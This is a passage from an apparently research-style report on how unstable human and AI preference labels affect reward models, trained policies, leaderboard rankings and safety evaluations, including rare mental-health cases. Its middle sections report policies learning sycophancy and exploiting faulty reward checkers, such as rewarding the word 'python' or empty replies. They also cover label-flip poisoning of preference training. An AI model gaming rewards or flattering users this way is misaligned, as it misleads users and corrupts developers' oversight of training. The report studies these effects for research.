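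Wu calls the lowest-margin pairs ambiguous but does not say whether they include pairs where the model's scores contradicted the label. If they do, the two results conflict. If they are the pairs with the most similar scores, the explanation may be that people agree about many of them even though a reward model has difficulty ranking them. Reversing those labels would then train the model to get subtle distinctions wrong.

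In either case, the experiment imitates reannotation poorly. Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas relabelling truly close pairs would change at most about half of the labels, in both directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary label changes on close pairs are especially harmful to a reward model.

### Small changes to near-certain preferences

In theory, a reward model can also be very sensitive to a few changed labels on clear pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time and prefer C to B only 2% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. A's lead over B is the sum of A's lead over C and C's lead over B. Adding score differences means multiplying odds:

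odds of A over B = (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 99 × 0.0204 = 2.02

The model therefore predicts that people would prefer A to B about 67% of the time.

Now suppose two models give slightly different probabilities that A is preferred to C, 99.99% and 98.01%, each about one percentage point away from the data. Both keep the 2% for C over B. The odds of A over B are then 204 to 1 in the first model and 1.005 to 1 in the second, so the first predicts that A would win 99.5% of the time and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives the first figure as 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The models differ this much on A and B even though their predictions are nearly identical for the comparisons in the data.

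This happens because odds change very quickly near certainty. Changing one of 100 labels comparing A with C can lower the preference for A from 99% to 98%. That cuts the odds from 99 to 49, and the prediction for A over B drops from 67% to 50%. Changing one label in 100 on a contested pair, from 60% to 59%, lowers the odds by only 4%, so the changes that matter most here are rare mistakes on obvious items.

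Xu and Kankanhalli tested this on a real language model by using direct preference optimisation to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third, and gave no examples comparing the first with the third. Relatively small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preference between the first and third from near 0% to near 100%. But some of the large shifts happened where the theory did not predict them. The researchers suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be the cause.

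The theory is also limited by its assumptions that models follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, that the set of options is fixed, and that preferences never form a cycle. The example also needs many labels on the same few replies. In a typical preference dataset, most replies appear in only one pair, so one pair affects another through features the replies share, such as length or tone. How strongly near-certain labels affect other predictions in that setting is an open question.

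Xu and Kankanhalli calculate that having annotators rank three or more replies at a time would reduce the sensitivity, though it would cost more. Developers can also stop a model from becoming too certain. In *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere describes training a reward model with a target probability of 0.999, instead of 1, for its most trusted labels. A model that matches this target scores the two replies 6.9 apart, whereas training with a target of 1 would keep increasing the difference.

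### Retraining on real labels

The most direct test would be to have people label a preference dataset twice, train several reward models on each set of labels, and compare them with models that differ only in their random seed. Few experiments do this. The kidney study did something similar with individuals' choices between patients, but most research on reward models uses simulated label swaps or labels from a single round. A few studies come closer by training on real labels that differ for the same pairs, or by replacing some of the labels.

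*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which several people labelled each pair of replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

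They then trained reward models on either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave that choice an average probability of 0.79, and the model trained on every label gave it 0.67. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. Training on every label keeps the dissenting labels that a majority vote removes, and here that real disagreement shrank the margins, much as random reversals do in theory.

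The margins did not reliably show which pairs divided annotators. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, scored the replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained on every annotator's labels failed to separate the two kinds of pairs well. A policy trained on such scores would learn almost as strong a preference when annotators were divided as when they agreed. But this study measured disagreement between annotators in a single round, and average margins do not show how many orderings would change if a developer used the other set of labels.

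An earlier study, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), varied which items the model learned from. It used pairs of summaries that several people had compared, and trained one reward model on the 2,000 pairs with the highest agreement, another on the 2,000 with the lowest, a third on pairs with a range of agreement levels and a fourth on a random sample. The model trained on the range was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate.

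The models also favored different qualities in summaries. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The high-agreement model's scores correlated at 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.35 with coherence. For the model trained on a range of agreement levels, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Removing contested pairs may therefore change which qualities a reward model rewards, as well as its accuracy. However, the labels themselves were the same, and each dataset was small.

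Asking for labels in a different form is another way to get a second opinion on the same replies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two replies separately on a five-point scale and then chose between them. The correlation between the preference and the difference in ratings was 0.90. But when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

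The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of label. On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 overall, and the standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices scored 91.5. The helpfulness model led by more on safety, 94.6 to 90.5, but trailed on reasoning, 95.8 to 97.9. A version of the Bradley-Terry method that also used how strongly annotators had preferred the winner scored 94.6 on safety with the same set of choices, so the training method could explain as much of the gap as the form of the labels.

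The best evidence that a few well-chosen labels can matter comes from replacing AI labels with human ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label pairs from HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries. They trained a reward model on these labels and used its margins to find the labels most likely to be wrong. They automatically reversed the most suspicious labels, got human labels for other hard pairs, and retrained the model, and they repeated this several times. The result matched full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. This supports the claim that it matters which labels change. But the new labels were meant to be better than the old ones, so the study does not show how relabeling at equal quality would affect a reward model.

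Developers already relabel data on a much larger scale. *Command A* reports that Cohere had a group of reward models relabel about 4 million lower-quality pairs for the first stage of training, then used about 350,000 higher-quality pairs for the second. The paper does not compare the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checks five public datasets with an independent reward model. The reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences in four of them, including UltraFeedback. The other 20% to 30% include both labels that a second annotator might well change and mistakes by the reward model.

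UltraFeedback is one dataset whose labels changed. According to Wu, a scoring bug went unnoticed for months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples. Because the prompts and replies stayed the same, training several reward models with different seeds on each version would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the seed.

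## Which model behaviours and evaluation results inherit the instability

Users see a chatbot's replies, a moderation decision, a safety grade or a place on a leaderboard, not a reward model's scores. Some of these outcomes average over thousands of labels, so random changes largely cancel out. Others depend on one item, the highest of many scores, a narrow gap between two models, a pass mark or a handful of similar training examples, so a few changed labels can alter them.

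### Averages and single decisions

The share of replies marked harmful is a simple average, so label changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the invented concentrated dataset, relabelling typically moved the share by only about 1.3 percentage points. With ten times as many items, it would typically move by about 0.4 points, even though about 1,710 labels would change. Yorke's reruns of an AI judge show the same cancelling in real data.

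Label changes cancel out only if they are about equally likely in both directions. If a new judge is stricter than the old one, a larger dataset only measures the stricter standard more precisely.

Averaging over many items does not make a decision about one item more stable. If 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a certain post, a second moderator would contradict the first 48% of the time, however many posts the platform handles.

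When a model makes the decision, randomness in training has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compares moderation models of similar accuracy that differ only in their random seed. It counts a decision as arbitrary if any of the models would have decided differently. It also measures pairwise disagreement, the share of model pairs that disagree about a post. Suppose nine of ten models would remove a post and one would keep it. The decision counts as arbitrary, but only nine of the 45 pairs (20%) disagree. If the models split five to five, 25 pairs (56%) disagree.

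The paper objects to arbitrary decisions because they are procedurally unfair. A platform can't justify removing a post by pointing to a rule if the model would have kept it with a different random seed, and the randomness may affect some groups more than others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the severity of the problem depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, rather than on how many models perform equally well. For example, a hundred models that differ on 1% of people do less harm than two that differ on 20%. The problem may therefore be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests.

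Models trained with different random seeds differ only because of randomness in training. Moderation models trained on two rounds of labels would probably differ more, but how much more is unknown. A person who makes the final decision might also ignore the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models affect people's decisions. It randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a college admissions reviewer sees. A platform could run the same test with two moderation models, each trained on a different round of labels.

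### Picking the best of many replies

A developer can use a reward model without training a policy, by generating N replies to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Wu tested this best-of-N selection on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, with 64 replies to each prompt from a small Google model. Wu used reward models trained with different shares of swapped labels to select the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 replies, then scored the selected replies with the reward model trained on unaltered labels.

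As the number of replies to choose from grew, every reward model gave its own picks higher scores, including the model trained with half the labels swapped. But when the model trained on clean labels scored that model's picks from 64 replies, they were no better than a random reply. With fewer labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring reply still helped, but less than it did with clean labels.

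The scores would rise whatever they measured, because the highest of 64 numbers is higher on average than the highest of two. If the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the best of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If they also had a correlation of ρ with true quality, which followed a bell curve too, the real gain in quality would average 2.3ρ standard deviations. Random label changes lower ρ, so the gain shrinks gradually, and a developer who watches only the reward model's scores will not notice.

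Wu's most striking result comes from swapping half the labels, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Anyone with a held-out test set would notice that, so this result doesn't fit Wu's description of the corruption as undetectable by standard accuracy. The clean reward model is also a weak standard of comparison, since the smaller of Wu's two clean models matched the human labels on only about two-thirds of the test pairs. The experiment therefore measures how far the picks fall short by the clean model's standard, and users might rate them differently.

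The winning reply may change even when the average gain is stable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds usually picked different winners from 16 replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain why. If a share u of possible replies score no higher than a given reply, best-of-N selection multiplies that reply's probability by N × u^(N−1). With 64 replies, one at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely as before, while one at the 90th percentile becomes less than a tenth as likely. Small changes in score near the top therefore determine which reply the user sees, while large changes among mediocre replies make almost no difference. If the top few replies are equally good, the user loses nothing when a different one wins.

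### When label changes average out in training

A policy learns through many small updates, so errors that vary at random from one update to the next can cancel. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short programming problems, where the reward came from running each program against three tests. The policy writes a group of programs for each problem, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If an error reverses the rewards for the whole group, the update points in exactly the wrong direction. If this happens to a random share p of groups, then:

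average update = (1 − p) × correct update − p × correct update = (1 − 2p) × correct update

Random swaps shrink a reward model's preferences by the same factor. At p = 30%, the average update still points the right way, at 40% of its full size. (Real training limits the size of updates, so the formula is only approximate.)

The main model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.49 on held-out problems before training and 0.89 late in training with correct rewards. Reversing the rewards for up to 20% of groups lowered the late-training score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by 0.02. Because there were only 90 held-out problems and a few runs per setting, the drop at 20% could be as large as 0.029. Reversing 40% or more lowered the score substantially.

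Reversing the labels of individual programs did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. The best score was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed, and 0.864 with 10% of individual programs reversed. One likely reason is that when every program in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Reversing every label in that group keeps the rewards equal, but reversing only one gives a failed program the highest reward.

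Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so using the smaller judge eliminated nearly half of the policy's improvement. They did only one run with each judge.

The artificial errors in this study were new each time a problem came up. A wrong preference label, by contrast, stays wrong on every pass through the data, and a fixed reward model repeats its mistakes in every update. Such errors can't cancel over time, but random ones can still cancel across pairs, because correct labels on similar pairs outweigh them.

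Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects direct preference optimisation. They corrupted labels from a large reward model, trained a small policy on them, and had the large model compare the policy's replies with its replies from before training. Up to 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and became harmful at 50%.

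Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm: random swaps, swaps concentrated on close pairs, and swaps caused by random errors in the scores. They conclude that the amount of noise matters rather than its type. But none of the three was designed to favour a particular kind of reply, so the conclusion doesn't cover label changes that do.

Newer results also show losses from label noise, but some were smaller than the loss from stopping training early. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), policies trained on three noisy versions of a dataset won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on clean labels, where 50% would mean equal quality. Those policies were trained for two passes through the data. A policy trained for only one pass through the clean data won 37.8%, less than two of the three policies trained on noisy labels.

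### When training amplifies them

When label changes share a direction, a small change in the labels can produce a much larger change in the policy. Shapira and colleagues analyse this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Training makes a behaviour more common if replies that show it tend to receive higher scores.

Suppose a policy endorses a certain false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. If 52.5% of labels favour endorsing over correcting, the reward model scores endorsements 0.1 higher than corrections. With the penalty β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7, and the rate rises from 20% to 40%. If 47.5% of labels favour endorsing, the rate falls to 8%. Switching five labels in 100 from correcting to endorsing makes the trained policy endorse the belief about five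 times as often.

If the labels lean towards endorsing half of these beliefs and towards correcting the other half, the average rate is 24%. That is close to the original 20%, so a benchmark covering many beliefs would show little change. But users would hear their belief endorsed 40% of the time if it was in the first half, and only 8% of the time if it was in the second.

These figures assume exact training, a reward model that learns the labels perfectly, and a policy that is initially about as likely to endorse the belief as not. If the initial policy almost never endorses the belief, the same difference in scores has hardly any effect.

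Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken opinion or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew in best-of-N selection, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others.

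This experiment did not change any labels, so it supports only the step from scores to behaviour. The theory covers the step from labels to scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lean in the scores depends on the average log-odds of the preferences, not on which kind of reply wins more comparisons. Suppose annotators compare one endorsement with ten corrections. In nine comparisons, 60% of labels favour the endorsement, and in the tenth, 99% favour the correction. The average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the scores lean towards correcting the user. If the 99% fell to 95%, the average would become positive (0.07) and the policy would learn to agree more often. As in Xu and Kankanhalli's example, a few changed labels on a clear case outweigh a majority on close ones.

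Experiments with deliberately patterned label changes also show that direction matters. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference data, with labels flipped either at random or according to the length of the replies:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips based on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
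| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels according to length lowered accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Accuracy did not fall steadily in either column, so the individual figures are probably imprecise, but the gap at 10% is too large to dismiss easily. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that accuracy fell quickly when flips depended on the content of the pair. Both results measure how well the policy's probabilities match preference labels and do not directly measure the replies it writes.

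Policies can also learn to exploit a consistent error. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of maths questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting, and the policy did not learn to use it.

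Whether a policy finds such a flaw can depend on chance. In one of the reviewed studies, an AI judge supplied the reward for maths problems. Training collapsed with five of ten random seeds, and in most of those runs the policy ended up giving empty replies, which the judge accepted. Reannotation could create or remove a similar flaw in a reward model, but the reviewed studies do not test this.

### Requests with few training examples

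A policy may have thousands of examples about coding but only a dozen about stopping a certain medicine. In the earlier example, where each label had a 60% chance of favouring the more likely answer, 15 labels produced a majority for the less likely answer about one time in five. With 51 labels this would happen about one time in 14, and with 101 about one time in 50.

With 100 narrow subjects and 15 such labels for each, a model that followed the majority on each subject would learn the less likely answer on about 21 of them. After another round of labelling, it would learn the less likely answer on a different set of about 21. Its advice would have changed on about a third of the subjects, while its average score across all 100 would barely move.

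In real models, training on one subject also affects behaviour on others, so the labels on each subject don't act as a separate vote. How much a label can affect the model also depends on the replies being compared. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that represents each reply as a list of numerical features. Swapping the label on a pair of replies shifts the pair's contribution to training by β times the difference between their features. This shift is the same throughout training, whether or not people agree about the pair.

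This limits the sceptic's argument that changes on close calls are harmless. Swapping the label on two nearly identical replies has almost no effect, but annotators can also be split over replies that differ greatly, such as the advice to see a doctor and the schedule for reducing a sleeping pill. A swapped label then has a large effect, and if few other pairs have similar features, little else in the data outweighs it. This argument is theoretical. The closest measurement is the variation between seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the score for one benchmark category varied more than six times as much as the overall score, with the labels unchanged.

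### Rankings of near-equals

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores, then ranks the language models by score. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would need to remove from this and similar leaderboards to change which model came first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

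| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

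Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. In those votes, a version of GPT-4 in second place had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without the losses it overtook the version of GPT-4 in first place. Removing three votes was enough to change the top five.

MT-bench's ranking was much more robust than those of the other leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the replies and the 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones, whereas the other leaderboards rely on whatever the public asks. MT-bench also compares only six models, and rankings are generally more robust when the gaps between scores are wider. The study does not separate the effects of these factors. Neither rankings based on human votes nor those based on AI votes were consistently more fragile.

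Rankings can be this fragile even when the labels are reliable. Huang and colleagues applied the same method to 109,892 results from professional basketball, where nobody disputes who won, and removing 17 of them (0.016%) changed the top team. These rankings all have a very small gap between first and second place.

Removing the most damaging votes is also very different from reannotation. Suppose model A beats model B in 5,010 of 10,000 votes. Removing just 21 of A's wins would put B ahead. If 2,000 random votes changed instead, about half would go each way, and the gap would typically move by about 90 votes. A's lead of 20 would disappear about 40% of the time. If A had 5,200 wins, it would lead by 400 votes. Removing 401 of those wins, or 4% of all votes, would still reverse the order, but 2,000 random changes would almost never do so.

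The worst-case test is therefore good at finding rankings that are nearly tied, but it does not estimate how likely another round of votes is to change them. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers that comes closer to doing so, in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Users lose little if two almost equal models swap places, but a company that advertises first place, or chooses which model to release by its rank, may act on a difference that doesn't exist.

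### Pass marks and the choice of judge

When a decision depends on a pass mark, a small change in the score can reverse it. Suppose a company releases a model only if at most 50 of 1,000 test replies are marked unsafe. Annotators always mark 28 of the replies unsafe and 932 safe, and each of the other 40 is equally likely to get either label. The number marked unsafe averages 48 and typically varies by about three, but the model would fail about one time in five, and two rounds of labelling would lead to opposite decisions about a third of the time. If the 28 replies were always marked safe instead, the 40 contested replies could never make the model fail.

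The question of whether a safety measure works has a similar threshold, at zero. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a small change to a model's weights, intended to restore safety that later training by other developers had weakened. Three AI judges labelled the replies, and the majority label counted. The researchers then scored the same replies with each judge alone. The table gives the average change in safety, in points, for four groups of models:

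| Group of models | Majority | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Gemma-3-4B alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Based on Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Based on Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Based on Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
| Based on Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

In three of the four groups, scoring with at least one of the single judges reversed the conclusion that the change had made the models safer. In the first two groups, the single-judge and majority results are not directly comparable, because Han and Takahashi left out two models from the first group and one from the second when they scored with single judges. In the third group, where both results cover the same models, the Llama judge's labels gave a loss of 3.8 points, while the majority labels gave a gain of 1.3.

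Thousands of test prompts did not prevent these reversals, because the judges differed consistently. Yorke's reruns used the same judge, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Here each judge had its own standard, and more prompts would have measured each standard more precisely without reducing the differences between them.

The judges were also poor. All three gave the same label to only 22.4% of about 276,000 replies, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. With two permitted labels, at least two of the three judges should always agree, but the published rates imply that no two agreed in about 6% of cases, so some answers must have been unusable. In one case, the label changed from compliance to refusal although both replies began "Yes, it's theoretically possible". Two of the judges are small models, and better ones might not disagree about the sign of an effect. In *UniSAFE*,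 three AI judges and human raters ranked all the models in the same order.

The outcomes differ in how label changes reach them and in how well researchers have tested this:

| Outcome | How label changes affect it | Best evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over many items | Random changes cancel, but a change of standard does not | Yorke's reruns of one AI judge | Strong for reruns of the same judge |
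| Decision about one item | The outcome can change with the label, because there is nothing to average over | *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* | Moderate for different seeds, untested for relabelling |
| Best of many replies | Small changes among the top scores decide the winner | Wu on average gains, and Eisenstein and colleagues on which reply wins | Moderate, with reward models as the standard |
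| Behaviour of a trained policy | Random changes mostly weaken learning, and training can amplify a shared lean | Plesner and colleagues on random errors, and Shapira and colleagues on amplification | Moderate, with artificial errors or existing biases |
| Ranking of near-equals | A few net votes can reverse a small gap | Huang and colleagues | Strong that some rankings are nearly tied, weak on how often relabelling would change them |
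| Pass mark or sign of an effect | A small shift in the score reverses the decision | Han and Takahashi | Moderate for a change of judge, limited by weak judges |
| Behaviour on requests with few examples | Too few similar labels to outvote random changes | Calculation, supported by the theory of Yang, Xu and Lai | Weak, with no direct test |

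## Rare and high-stakes cases

The last premise of the argument is that label changes affect items that matter. For safety, these most obviously include rare and dangerous situations, such as a conversation with someone planning suicide. Labels on such items may or may not be less stable than labels on other items. An item is rare if few items in the dataset share its category, high-stakes if a wrong label could contribute to serious harm, and contested if repeated labels are split.

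An item can be rare, high-stakes or hard to judge without being the other two. A reply that suddenly switches to Portuguese is rare, but any annotator can spot it and it does little damage. A reply that gives out a singer's home address is high-stakes, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable, and such replies may be common in a test set of hazardous prompts. The annotators who marked uses of "rather than" disagreed, although the phrase is neither rare nor dangerous. In the kidney study, people nearly always repeated their answers to the uncontroversial cases, even though the fictional patients' lives depended on them.

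Rarity also depends on where the items come from. Messages about suicide make up a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic but all of a test set about suicide. When a label is rare, its instability is hard to see in an overall agreement figure, though rarity does not itself make the label unstable.

### When 99% agreement hides a 40% change

Suppose a company labels 10,000 replies twice. Each round marks 100 replies as harmful, and 60 of those are the same in both rounds:

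| | Harmful in round 2 | Harmless in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful in round 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless in round 1 | 40 | 9,860 |

The rounds agree on 9,920 replies, or 99.2%, yet 40% of the harmful labels have changed. Raw agreement would be 100% if every harmful label stayed the same and 98.0% if none did, a difference of only two percentage points.

Kappa exposes the problem. Two rounds that each marked 1% of replies at random would agree on 0.01² + 0.99² = 98.02% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.992 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.60. With no harmful labels in common, it would be −0.01. More generally, if both rounds mark a share π of the items as harmful, and a share s of those labels is the same in both, then:

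κ = (s − π) / (1 − π)

When a single category is rare (π is small), its kappa is almost equal to s, the share of its labels that stay the same after reannotation.

This no longer works if the company pools several categories into one kappa. Suppose annotators sort the 10,000 replies into three groups. Each round marks 2,000 as rude, with 1,900 in common, and 100 as encouraging self-harm. Both rounds mark the remaining 7,900 as neither, and every disagreement is between one of the two problem labels and "neither". The result depends on how many of the self-harm labels are the same in both rounds:

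| Self-harm labels in common | Raw agreement | Kappa for all three labels | Kappa for self-harm alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 98.0% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 97.2% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 96.0% | 0.88 | −0.01 |

Even when every self-harm label has changed, the pooled kappa is 0.88, above the widely used threshold of 0.8. Kappa's chance correction adjusts for how common each label is, but pooled kappa still depends mostly on the common labels.

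A separate kappa for each category is better, but it does not show why the labels changed. The table with 60 shared labels could arise in at least two ways. In the first, 60 replies are so plainly harmful that every annotator marks them, and each of the other 9,940 has a 0.4% chance of a stray harmful label. That adds about 40 stray labels per round, nearly always on different replies. In the second, 167 replies each have a 60% chance of a harmful label and the rest have none. Annotators then mark about 100 of the 167 as harmful in each round, and about 60 in both.

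If the changes come from stray labels, the truly harmful replies get the same label in both rounds. If they come from contested replies, no group of replies is reliably labeled harmful, and both rounds miss the same 27 or so of the 167. A third round on the 80 disputed replies would distinguish these explanations, because it would mark about 48 of them as harmful if they were contested and almost none if the labels were strays.

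### How rare the cases are in practice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, reports more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages would correspond to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

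The shares of messages are smaller still, with about 0.01% indicating possible psychosis or mania and 0.05% containing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore include about one message of the first kind and five of the second. If three of those five kept their label in a second round of labeling, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such messages that keep their label would run from about 15% to 95%. Measuring label stability in rare categories requires separate, much larger samples.

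OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect such figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 80% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. If the true share is 0.15%, the estimate is 0.17%. If a revised definition raises the false-positive rate to 0.10%, the estimate rises to 0.22%. That adds about 400,000 people a week, although more than 99.9% of users keep the same label.

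OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports safer replies in difficult cases but gives no new estimates of how common those cases are. It also identifies another reason labels might change. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. Two annotators could therefore label the same message differently because one had seen more of the user's history.

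Judging a chatbot's reply is a separate labelling task from recognising distress. For the 2025 post, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. The conversations were selected, so undesirable replies may not have been rare. If half the replies were undesirable, this agreement would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The post does not give the share of undesirable replies, so readers cannot tell which range is closer.

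OpenAI uses AI judges for its published safety scores. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of replies that avoided disallowed content on deliberately difficult cases, before and after an update. The score rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions, and fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. Random changes in the judges' verdicts could hardly explain the gain on mental health, but they might explain the fall on extremism, which would amount to eight verdicts in a test of 1,000 replies.

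### Two panels of clinicians

Two studies had clinicians rate AI replies to people in distress and found very different levels of agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the quality. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians applied a safety test called VERA-MH to 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

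The choice of statistic does not explain the gap. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, which was 0.15 for all their ratings together. The studies differed in several other ways:

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different orientations | Six clinicians at one company |
| Material | Single replies about ten kinds of mental health risk | Conversations of up to 20 turns, with a focus on suicide risk |
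| Scale | Eight five-point scales | Four categories in each of five areas |
| Rubric | A description of each point on the scale | 30 specific items, with the most serious deciding the category |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations |

The rubric probably matters a lot, because the psychiatrists often disagreed about standards rather than about what a reply contained. One of the eight qualities was how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on this quality, explaining that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

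The VERA-MH rubric settles this dispute in advance by classifying a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. Clinicians only need to check for the reminder, so A and C might well have given the same rating. But a different company could write a rubric that classifies the omission as dangerous, and its clinicians might agree just as often. Changing the rubric would then change many labels at once while agreement stayed high.

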